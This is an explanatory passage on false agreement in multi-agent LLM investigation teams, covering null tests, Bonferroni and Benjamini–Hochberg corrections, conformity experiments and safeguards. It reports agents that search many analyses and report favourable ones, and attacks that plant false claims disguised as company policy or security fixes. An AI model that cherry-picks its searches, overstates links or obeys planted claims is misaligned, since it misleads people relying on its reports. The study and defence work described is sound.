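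The way the stories were made probably favours such a method. *MuSR* (2023), the source of the mysteries, generates each story from a short list of facts about every suspect. The murderer is the one with a means, a motive and an opportunity, and a simple program can identify them from the list. A model that checks every suspect against the same few points therefore nearly reverses the process that produced the story. Real investigators have no guarantee that the guilty person will satisfy a checklist or even appear in the documents.

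The stories do contain false leads. For example, a suspect may belong to a gang, which is suspicious but irrelevant to the murder. A model that connects the gang to the killing may accuse the wrong person and lose a point, so the test does penalise some spurious links. But the model only has to identify the most likely murderer, so it could treat all the suspects as probably involved and still get full marks by ranking the right one first.

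The other experiments have a similar limit. In Zhao and colleagues' question sets, one of the listed options is always right. Cheng and colleagues discarded any event whose outcomes all paid the same, so every remaining question had a best choice. This makes scoring easy and is reasonable for studying how well a system chooses, but it doesn't test the most important decision in a search for hidden links, which is whether there is a link at all.

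Such a test can even rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose only 10 of 100 cases contain a real link. System A always names a link, and finds the right one in 90% of the cases that have one. System B finds the right link in 80% of those cases, but correctly answers "no connection" in 95% of the cases without a link.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test where every case has a link | 90% | 80% |
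| True links reported in the 100 cases | 9 | 8 |
| False links reported in the 100 cases | 90 or 91 | about 5 |
| Share of reported links that are real | 9% | about 64% |

A buyer who saw only the test score would choose A. If a procedure like ACH or PRISM works by making a model compare suspects more carefully, it will improve the test score, but it may also make the model more confident that the most plausible suspect is guilty in a case where nobody did anything.

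### When "nothing" is the right answer

Some existing tests do allow a negative answer. Prediction market questions are often about whether something will happen by a certain date, and the correct answer is frequently "no". Cheng and colleagues include some such questions, but their main results combine them with all the others. Assessing false alarms would require knowing how often the system predicted "yes" when the outcome was "no".

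*Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, by Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, comes closer to a suitable design by turning ACH into a calculation for forecasting from news. A model lists signs that would distinguish the possible outcomes, rates how strongly each sign points towards or away from each outcome, and judges how clearly each sign appears in ten news articles. The calculation gives more weight to signs that separate the outcomes well. Unlike Heuer's rule, it also counts supporting evidence.

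The questions concern company earnings, prediction markets and relations between pairs of countries. For each question, the researchers first record the current situation, such as a month of peace between two countries. The system then has to predict whether the outcome will match that situation ("comply") or not ("surprise"). "Comply" can be the correct answer, and it is the closest that any of these tests has to an answer of "there is nothing here". The paper does not yet give results.

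The main score will use only the cases in which something changed. The researchers chose this because predicting no change is often too easy. About 83% of the questions in one of their sets resolve as "no", so a system could do well there without reading any news. But "surprise" is the right answer in every case that changed, so a system that raised the alarm every time would score 100%. If 90 of 100 country pairs had stayed as they were, it would also have raised 90 false alarms, which would appear only in the separate results for stable cases. Readers interested in spurious links will need those secondary results.

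The method adds up the scores from all the articles, so a claim that eight newspapers took from one agency report could count eight times unless the search step removes the copies.

The clearest test in which the right answer was "nothing" used single models without any of these techniques. In Carro and colleagues' medical scenarios, no treatment made any difference, but the models still rated the treatments as partly effective on average. An experimenter could test a team the same way by giving the port agents a set of companies known to be unrelated, once with an ACH-style procedure and once without, and counting the owners they claim to find.

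## How can a reported link be tested against chance?

An investigator can shuffle the material so that its real links disappear, run the same team of agents again and count the links it still reports. Standard statistical corrections also help, but they require knowing how often each match occurs by chance, and open-source investigators seldom know that. On simulated data with no pattern, four recent agents working alone reported a pattern in 16% to 44% of cases. No published study appears to have measured whether agents raise that rate by talking to each other in a search for hidden links.

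### Why many searches find something

Suppose a false link has a 5% chance of passing any one check. An agent that tries 20 independent checks has a 64% chance of seeing the link pass at least one, and five such agents together have a 99% chance. No agent has to cheat for this to happen. Each may report a check that looks sensible by itself, and a reader who sees only that check can't tell how many others failed.

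Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents nearly 5,000 times on three datasets to test whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. For each dataset, every agent received the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate, but chose how to clean the data, which other factors to adjust for and which statistical model to use. On the television question, the analyses that passed an audit included both positive and negative estimates.

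The researchers also varied the model and the persona, a passage in the prompt that sets the agent's attitude. With the most sceptical persona, the agent expected the hypothesis to be false. With the most extreme one, it was instructed to find the strongest possible support without fabricating data. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Another AI agent audited the runs and rejected a third of them overall, and 57% of those with the most extreme persona. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

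Expecting a certain answer made only a modest difference in that experiment. It made a larger difference in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), where each agent ran 100 analyses over ten rounds and then chose one to report. One question was whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Some agents had a pro-immigration persona and others an anti-immigration one, but all were told to be rigorous. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, moved apart as the agents searched, and moved further apart when the agents chose what to report. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the final reports, so checking the method in a report may not reveal the search behind it.

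In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents the same data with different prompts and asked whether they could forecast market returns. Claude Opus 5.5 said yes in 46% of cases with a neutral prompt, 61% when an added sentence said that earlier research had found a real signal, and 32% when the sentence said that success was very unlikely. A brief for the port team that mentions "earlier reports of a common owner" could likewise make the team more likely to report a link.

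Varied results are not necessarily errors, and human researchers disagree too. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026), at least five people reanalysed the data behind each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance.

Agreement among many analyses can also mislead. *NIBench* (2026) describes a test of brain-imaging research in which Claude Opus 5.5 accepted a claim after 94% of its analyses found a significant effect. But all the analyses used the same participants, and the agent's own uncertainty range included the possibility of no effect. Similarly, searching one company register in twenty ways still provides only one source.

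### Correcting for the number of comparisons

A p-value is the chance of seeing a match at least as strong as the observed one if the pair has no real link. Researchers often accept a result when this chance is below 0.05. With 200 names there are 19,900 possible pairs, so researchers using that rule would accept nearly 1,000 pairs even if none were linked.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here that gives 0.05 / 19,900, or about 2.5 in a million, which keeps the chance of any false link in the whole investigation at or below 5%.

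This standard is demanding. Suppose again that agents compare each pair on ten independent points, and that each point matches by chance in one in a thousand unlinked pairs.

| Evidence for a link | p-value | Below 2.5 in a million? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one match | 0.01 | No |
| At least two matches | 0.000045 | No |
| At least three matches | 0.00000012 | Yes |

Chance alone would produce only about one pair with two matches in the whole set. The correction requires three matches, so it may discard many real links to avoid one false one.

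In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict goal. Their method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false links among those reported. To keep it at 5%, an analyst takes four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit, equal to its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of comparisons.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
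4. Accept that link and every link above it in the list.

Suppose a team has compared ten pairs. The table shows the six smallest p-values, and the other four are all above 0.1.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |

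The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the method accepts the first five links, including the one at rank 3, whose p-value is slightly above its own limit. Bonferroni would accept two, and the uncorrected rule would accept six.

Suppose the strongest evidence among the 200 names is 19 pairs with two matches each, which gives each pair a p-value of 0.000045. Bonferroni's method rejects all 19 links. Benjamini and Hochberg's method accepts them all, because its limit at rank 19 is slightly higher, at 0.000048, but about one of the 19 is probably accidental.

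The method's guarantee holds if the comparisons are independent, and under some kinds of dependence. Links between names can depend heavily on one another. For example, if 40 unrelated companies use the same registration agent, that one address creates 780 matching pairs. A stricter version of the method works under any dependence, but for 19,900 comparisons it lowers every limit to about a tenth of its original value.

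The bigger obstacle is that most open-source evidence has no p-value. To calculate one for a port official and a contractor who stayed at the same hotel, an analyst would need to know how many hotels the town has, how often people in the trade visit and whether there was a conference that week. The agent may also decide what counts as a match only after reading the records. If the hotel list had shown nothing, the agent might have reported a shared school instead, so the number of comparisons includes every coincidence it would have accepted. A model's stated confidence can't replace the missing p-value, because it can also be high for a coincidence.

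### Running the team on shuffled material

A null test counts false reports directly, so it does not need p-values. The experimenter swaps dates, places or names among the records to break any real links, then runs the same team with the same question, tools and budget. False links caused by a leading question, a long search or a persuasive agent should appear in this run too.

If a team reports 40 links in the real corpus and an average of 30 in the shuffled versions, up to about three quarters of the 40 may be due to chance. The share could be lower because a team that spends time on real links may have less time to find accidental ones. The test does not show which of the 40 are real.

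One shuffled run is not enough, because the number of links varies from run to run. If accidental links arise independently at an average of 30 per run, about one shuffled run in 20 will produce 40 or more, so the surplus of ten might be luck. Comparing counts at each level of confidence also helps. If 12 of the 40 links have the team's highest rating and shuffled runs average two such links, about two of the 12 are probably accidental.

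Researchers have already run null tests on single agents with numerical data. Liu gave each agent 700 months of simulated returns and eight possible predictors. The agent had to either build a forecast that would beat a simple average or conclude that none would. In 110 samples no predictor worked, and in another 80 one predictor had a weak but real effect. Liu then repeated the test, this time telling the agents to report success only if they could reject chance at the 5% level after allowing for everything they had tried.

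| | False alarms, no rule | False alarms, with rule | Real effects found, no rule | Real effects found, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Conventional test, corrected for multiple comparisons | 8% | – | 56% | – |

The rule nearly eliminated false alarms, but under it the two OpenAI models missed most of the real effects. Without the rule, Opus and Terra found more real effects than the conventional test, largely because they reported success more readily. When Liu loosened the test until it gave as many false alarms as each agent, none of the three agents clearly beat it.

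*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another test in which repeated searching raised the rate of false alarms. Eleven models analysed experiments in which the treatment had no effect. They reported an effect 11.1% of the time when they could revise their analysis for ten rounds after seeing the results, and 6.8% of the time when they had to fix the analysis of each batch of data before seeing it. An investigator could copy the second procedure by having the team write down what would count as a link before it opens a new set of records.

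### What else shuffling can break

Shuffling can remove ordinary patterns along with the real links. Companies in one city often share banks, lawyers and addresses simply because they are neighbours. If the experimenter swaps addresses across the whole country, these patterns disappear, so the shuffled runs produce too few accidental links and the team looks more reliable than it is. Swapping only among companies of the same city, trade and period keeps more of these patterns, but if a group is very small, the swap may leave some real links in place.

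It can also create impossible records, such as a company that wins a contract before it exists. An agent that notices this may reject links just because the records are impossible, or may stop trusting the material. Either reaction again makes the count of false links too low.

To limit the disruption to the data, Miao and colleagues shuffled only the immigration figures between countries and survey years, leaving the survey answers and other national statistics in place. Agents with opposing personas still reached opposing conclusions, and the gap between them was 40% as large as on the real data. But even this shuffle probably removed more than the link being tested, because a country's immigrant share normally changes slowly and would jump from one survey to the next after shuffling.

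Models may also already know the real answers. In early trials by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. An agent that remembers who owns a famous shipping firm, or can look it up online, may report the real link even if the shuffled register lists a different owner. A null test therefore needs invented names and a closed set of documents.

The altered material can contain new patterns. In an earlier version of Liu's experiment, the simulated returns reused sequences from a limited pool of real data. Some agents built models that recognised a repeated sequence and predicted what came next. Someone should therefore read a sample of the supposedly false links before counting them.

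### Separating conversation from extra searching

A null test can show that a team reports too many links, but not whether conversation causes the excess. To find that out, an experimenter should compare three arrangements that use the same total compute: one agent working alone, several agents that work separately and pool their answers, and several that read one another's output. The effect of conversation is the difference in the number of links reported by the last two.

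The material should be a shuffled corpus with, say, 20 invented links planted in it. The experimenter can then count the false links each group reports and the planted links it misses. If the talking agents report more false links and more planted ones, they may only have become less strict. To compare the groups fairly, the experimenter can adjust the thresholds until both report the same number of false links, then check which group misses fewer planted ones.

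The number of false links depends heavily on how the agents' answers are combined. Suppose each of five agents wrongly reports 1% of unlinked pairs, and their errors are independent. Among 200 names, keeping every link that any agent reports gives about 970 false links, while requiring three agents to agree gives fewer than one. Real agents will do worse under a majority rule because their errors overlap. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families that was worth about two independent votes.

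The single agent also needs a fair share of the computing budget. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model answered 57.3% of hard exam questions correctly with a standard prompt. When asked to work carefully and try several approaches, it scored 66.7% and used about 620 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Debate among agents scored 60.7% and used about 17,400 tokens.

Several studies include all three arrangements, although they do not always match the amount of computation exactly. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small models with one answer, nine separate answers, or three agents debating for three rounds. *MADIAVE* (2025) allowed GPT-4o ten calls to infer unstated product features. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, included web research, which is closer to open-source work.

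| | Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents that talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Accuracy of claims in biographies | 54.6% | 64.6% | 55.6% |
| *MADIAVE* | Product features | 85.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% |

The biography task comes closest to testing for false links, because its score is the share of checkable claims about a person that a reference article supports. On that task, separate answers beat debate by nine points. On web research, the agents that talked to each other did much better than the separate ones, but the system only joined the separate agents' reports together, without comparing them or taking a vote. Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents multiply errors by 17.2, but that figure estimates extra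 work from the agents' logs. Failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Debate also did slightly better than pooled answers in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), with a best score of 70.0% against 68.7%. The agents in these comparisons were not asked to find hidden links in material where most pairs have no link.

Accuracy alone can hide a change in the type of error. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) counts both false alarms and misses when models look for errors. Agents that argued for opposing answers missed many more errors, and did worse overall than the stronger agent alone in all three pairs tested. In an investigation, such a debate might lead a team to reject real links as well as false ones.

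Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents analyse the same stock-market data separately, then let them read the five top-rated reports. Results became much more alike among agents that converged on the same measure, but often through imitation. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. The questions had no known right answer, so the experiment could not show whether the agents became more accurate.

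*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) gave agents questions with known answers and had them either debate or reconsider alone. Debate made all three agents agree on a wrong answer more often. After twelve rounds, the answers of three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents that reconsidered alone.

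## Which safeguards reduce false agreement, and what do they cost?

The safeguards that did best in tests either kept agents apart until they had answered or gave them evidence from outside the group. Telling agents to stand firm takes little extra computing, but it makes them reject correct answers from other agents. Checking claims as they pass between agents stopped most planted errors but took roughly three to eight times as much computing. The tests used quizzes, calculations and similar tasks rather than searches for hidden links.

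### Resisting errors and accepting corrections

An agent that never changes its mind can't be misled or corrected by its peers. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured how 23 open-weight models responded to both misleading and correct peers. Each model first answered every question alone. It then saw answers from invented peers, who all gave the same wrong answer if the model had been right and the right answer if it had been wrong. "Resistance" is the share of right answers the model kept, and "Receptivity" is the share of wrong answers it changed to the right one.

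| | General exam questions (MMLU) | Hard science questions (GPQA) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 74.9% | 41.1% | 17.8% |
| Receptivity | 59.6% | 70.0% | 94.3% |

Models followed the group more when they were less able to check the answer themselves, whether the group was right or wrong. The factual questions are most like asking who owns a company, because nobody can work out the answer by reasoning. Models working alone answered only 9.4% of these questions correctly.

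The researchers then tried six ways of reducing conformity. The table shows how five of them changed the two measures, in percentage points. "Empowered persona" and "reflection" come from *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025). The first encourages the model to think independently before it decides, and the second has it double-check its decision.

| Method | Resistance, exam questions | Receptivity, exam questions | Resistance, factual questions | Receptivity, factual questions |
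|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Empowered persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Change only for a reason you can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reason step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Apart from step-by-step reasoning, every method that clearly raised Resistance lowered Receptivity. On a graph of the two measures, these methods and the version with no intervention lie close to one downward line, which the researchers call a frontier. Six points are few for fitting a line, but the slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on the exam questions and within all 23 on the other two sets. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the "reason you can name" instruction to avoid the trade-off, but it showed the same trade-off. They attribute this to the model being unable to distinguish a confident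 peer who is wrong from one who is right, so an instruction can make the model favour its own answer but can't limit this to the cases where it should.

Whether reflection improves accuracy overall depends on how often the group is wrong. On the exam questions, it saved 7.9 right answers per hundred cases in which the agent was right and the group wrong, but prevented 15.3 corrections per hundred cases in which the group was right and the agent wrong. Reflection therefore helps overall only if the first situation is at least about twice as common as the second. That could be true in a search for hidden links, where most candidates are false.

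Step-by-step reasoning avoided the trade-off in part of the test. In the 20 exam subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised Resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and Receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. It changed neither much in the 37 subjects that depend on recall, and on the science and factual questions it raised one measure and lowered the other, as the other methods did. The researchers divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, which is a reason for caution, although an outside rater who saw only their written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

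Reasoning seems to help when it gives the agent evidence that the group did not supply. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or another tool to provide such evidence where reasoning can't, but they have not tested this. For the port team, this might mean checking the company register.

The peers were scripted and answered only once, and each instruction was tested in only one wording. The same wording may also work better for some models than others. Qwen2-7B readily accepted its peers' answers, while the Llama 3 models tended to reject them, and Weng and colleagues found it hard to write prompts that changed either tendency.

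### Private answers before discussion

Agents can't follow one another if each commits to an answer before reading anyone else's. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) suggests how much this can help. Six agents answered 1,317 questions over up to ten rounds, while an attacker planted false claims or corrupted the checking. In the first round, agents had not read one another's answers. The defence in the last column combines several safeguards described below.

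| Rounds | Accuracy without a defence | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 81.2% | 86.7% |
| 10 | 76.2% | 84.2% |

Stopping after one round was almost as accurate as running five rounds with the full defence, and needed far less computation. More discussion made the answers worse with or without the defence. Discussion may reduce accuracy less when there is no attacker.

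A team can also limit discussion. In *CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents first answer privately, and the system groups those with the same answer. Only the most confident agent in each group joins the discussion, and a formula removes exchanges that seem unlikely to help. With Qwen2.5-14B, this method took half as long as ordinary debate and was roughly as accurate.

The researchers found that most exchanges corrected nothing. In debates on school mathematics, at most 17% of the agent pairs they examined involved a wrong answer becoming right, partly because many answers were already right. A simple score, which was high when the other agent was confident and disagreed, could help predict which exchanges would be useful. A helpful exchange scored higher than an unhelpful one 74% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

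Grouping is appealing for link analysis because if three agents propose the same spurious link, the others hear it from one agent instead of three. But the system chooses that agent by confidence, and an agent can also be highly confident in a link that is only a coincidence.

Agents that work privately can't combine partial evidence. One agent may have the address that two companies share, while another has the list of everyone registered there, and each clue means little without the other. A team therefore needs a second stage in which agents exchange documents, because voting on their private conclusions doesn't share the evidence.

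### Different models instead of copies

Jamshidi also tested whether a team of different models does better than copies of one model. The hallucination rate here is the share of an agent's claims that are false and lack support.

| Team of six | Accuracy, no defence | Hallucination rate, no defence | Hallucination rate, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 only | 77.1% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max only | 82.4% | 10.4% | 6.6% |
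| DeepSeek-V4-Pro only | 84.6% | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| Two of each | 81.2% | 11.8% | 7.2% |

The mixed team was about as accurate as the average of the other three teams, and less accurate than the team of six DeepSeek copies. Replacing good agents with weaker ones can lower accuracy more than variety raises it. A designer who doesn't know which model will do best on a new task may still prefer a mixed team, because it avoids relying entirely on the worst model.

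The number of different first answers is also a weak predictor of the gain from debate. Zhu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.07 and 0.02.

The choice of model may matter more than the mix of models. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one model abandoned 1.8% of its correct exam answers when a group unanimously gave a wrong one, while another abandoned 83.7%. Model size did not predict the difference. Models that were more accurate alone tended to resist better, but they also tended to accept fewer corrections. Steadiness on one task does not guarantee steadiness on another. Yi-1.5-34B was the steadiest model on both multiple-choice sets but gave up 63% of its correct answers on the factual questions.

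### Tracking where each claim came from

A provenance record can stop one claim from looking like several. Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that sits between agents and examines every message before it reaches the next one. It works as follows:

1. It splits the message into small claims that someone could check separately.
2. It compares each claim with a graph of earlier claims, which records their sources, times and relations to one another.
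3. It marks a claim green if confirmed claims imply it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
4. It passes on green claims and sends red ones back to the agent with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite.
5. Depending on the setting, it either checks yellow claims against outside evidence or passes them on with a warning.

After a fixed number of attempts, the layer leaves out any claim that is still red. It may pass on a yellow claim it can't resolve, with a warning, but it does not add that claim to the confirmed record.

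The researchers planted errors in teams built with three software frameworks. They stated some errors plainly and disguised others as company policy or an urgent security fix. The tasks involved data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. In the table, a "clean" result is one without the planted error, and the token and time figures are averages over runs with a clean and usable result.

| Protection | Clean results | Clean and usable results | Tokens | Seconds |
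|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Layer, yellow claims only tagged | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Layer, yellow claims from central agents checked | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Layer, all yellow claims checked | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

In a related test, teams with no protection produced a clean result only 2% of the time. They used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds. The lightest version of the layer provides most of the benefit and uses nearly three times as many tokens, while the strictest uses nearly eight times as many.

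The 89% is an average, and some combinations did much worse. When errors were disguised as company policy in the LangGraph framework, the lightest version kept only 58% of results clean.

Blocking bad claims was essential to the strict version. When it could only identify them, clean results fell to 3%, although the team still used about 35,000 tokens. Warnings may be almost useless if agents can ignore them.

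A spurious link would be harder for the layer to catch than many planted errors. A false claim about a task's instructions may contradict something already on record, but a claim that two companies have the same owner usually contradicts nothing. The layer would mark it yellow, and the lightest version would pass it on with a tag. The stricter versions would search for evidence, but in the tests they could consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and an investigator has no equivalent for hidden owners. If the layer confirms a false link, it will mark later claims that follow from it green.

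### Outside checks and changing trust

Jamshidi's defence combines three mechanisms. A verifier checks each claim against outside evidence. Agents whose claims fail this check lose influence, and those with too many failures drop out. The trust weight of an agent is

*w* = 1 / (1 + *λH*),

where *H* is the share of its claims that the verifier judged false and *λ* sets how severe the penalty is. If *λ* is 5, an agent with no false claims has a weight of 1, and an agent with one false claim in ten has a weight of 0.67. In the main version, an agent drops out when more than 20% of its claims are false.

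Under attack, the full defence lowered the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2% and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. The verifier contributed most, lowering the hallucination rate to 8.9% by itself, compared with 9.7% for trust weights alone and 10.4% for dropping agents alone. Without an attacker, the rate was already low and fell from 1.8% to 1.2%.

For a team whose agents were already exchanging messages, the defence added only about 10% to the tokens and 17% to the cost. But even without the defence, the team used six times as many tokens as a single agent.

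Dropping agents creates a trade-off much like the one between Resistance and Receptivity. A stricter limit of 10% lowered the hallucination rate further, to 6.1%, but it excluded an average of 1.9 of the six agents. Accuracy was only 84.1%, apparently because the excluded agents had also been giving right answers.

The defence depends on the verifier's accuracy. When Jamshidi randomly altered 20% of the verifier's decisions, the hallucination rate rose to 10.1%. At 30% it was 11.9%, the same as with no defence, and at 40% the defence did harm. The verifier agreed with human judges on 93% of a sample of 1,000 claims, but those claims were answers to quiz questions. A verifier is likely to make more mistakes about ownership that someone has tried to hide, and its errors may not be random, since it might repeatedly confirm plausible but false links.

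The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain because the paper's tables do not always agree. For example, the defended team's hallucination rate is 8.1% in the table of costs but 7.2% elsewhere. The direction of the effect is the same throughout.

### Critics and recorded reasons

An assigned critic helps only if it contributes something useful. The "devil's advocate" in Hussain and Nielbo's test gave a second wrong answer to break the group's unanimity. This had no clear effect on average, and on the exam questions it lowered Resistance in 14 of the 23 models. When a dissenter gave the correct answer instead, the group overturned 15.3% of correct exam answers rather than 22.8%, and 54.9% of correct factual answers rather than 71.0%.

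Soffer and colleagues found almost no benefit from a single correct dissenter. Their groups were larger, with seven peers, which may have reduced one dissenter's influence. Even if a correct dissenter helps, a designer can't ensure that a critic will be right.

Another proposal is to have agents record why their beliefs change. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by Li, Wang and colleagues, defines a belief as any stored claim that guides what an agent does next. Each belief has a strength, a level of uncertainty, a trail of evidence, a rating of the source and a score for how easily manipulation could change it. A filter rejects large changes that have little evidence behind them and seem to come from persuasive framing.

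The system also limits how far agreement among agents can change a belief. It multiplies the group's influence by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the sources are independent, how much evidence supports the claim, whether the agents may be coordinating, and whether agreement extends beyond one cluster of agents. If three agents repeat the same newspaper article, for example, their agreement should count for little. The formula does not fix the weight of each factor.

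This safeguard addresses false consensus more directly than most, but the evidence is limited. A prototype reduced unsafe responses to attempts at deception from 68% to 8% of 1,013 cases, and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. It also stopped every attack in 400 cases involving tools and memory. Neither test measured whether a group came to agree on something false.

Recorded reasons could also mislead other agents. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, a wrong answer with a one-line reason was slightly more persuasive than the answer alone. A record is safer if it names the document that prompted the change, because other agents can then open that document.

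### When a program can check the answer

False agreement is much easier to prevent in mathematics when a program can reject every wrong step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents with a shared database produced such a proof again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that this took 30 hours.

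When agents write proofs in Lean, their agreement does not affect whether Lean accepts a proof. If 1,000 agents all believed a false intermediate theorem, they could waste time trying to prove it, but Lean would not accept the proof. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

Open-source analysis has such checks for only parts of the work. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a document, that a meeting came before a tender, or that 3,000 companies use one address, but not that nobody secretly owns two of those companies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks of individual agents might compound into unwanted results across a whole system. A tendency to find shared addresses suspicious could be one such quirk, and no program would reject the resulting conclusion.

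### One false link in a team of five

Suppose the port team has three agents that search (one each for company registers, news and court records), a coordinator and a writer. Two companies, Alder and Birch, have the same address but no other connection. The address belongs to a registration agent with 3,000 clients. The false link enters the report in five steps:

1. The register agent notices the address and reports that Alder and Birch probably have the same owner.
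2. The news agent finds an article that says so too. Its author relied on the same register entry.
3. The court agent has found nothing about the pair, but agrees after reading the other two.
4. The coordinator counts three agents in favour and marks the link as established.
5. The writer presents it as a fact.

Alder does have the same owner as a third company, Cedar. The only sign is a court filing showing that Cedar's director personally guaranteed a loan to Alder. Only the court agent has found the filing.

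| Safeguard | Effect on the false link (Alder and Birch) | Risk to the true link (Alder and Cedar) |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers and a majority vote | Prevents step 3, but two of the three searchers still propose the link, so it passes | Rejected, because only one searcher found it |
| Different models | Probably none, since any model can find the address suspicious | Small, unless a weaker model misses the filing |
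| Provenance and a two-source rule | Stops it at step 4 by tracing the article back to the register | Rejected, because it also has one source |
| Outside check of the inference | Stops it at step 1 by finding the other 3,000 clients | Rejected if the register lists a stand-in as Cedar's owner |
| Trust weights | None at first, if the register agent has a clean record | Lost if the court agent has dropped out after earlier errors |
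| Recorded reasons | Stops the court agent at step 3, since it has no new document | Small, because the filing is new evidence |
| Instruction to stand firm | May stop the court agent at step 3 | The coordinator may refuse to accept the filing |

The vote accepts the false link and rejects the true one because evidence for the false link is easier to find. Requiring all three searchers to agree would reject the false link, but it would still reject the true one.

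The outside check acts earliest and may need only one search, but the verifier has to check how many unrelated companies also use the address that Alder and Birch share. If it checks only whether the two share an address, it will find that they do, and the false link will pass and seem confirmed.

To avoid losing the true link, the team could apply the two-source rule only to what the writer states as fact, and keep single-source claims on a separate list instead of deleting them. The coordinator would then see the court filing and could send an agent to look for the loan agreement. Every claim on the list would need another search, and most will be coincidences.
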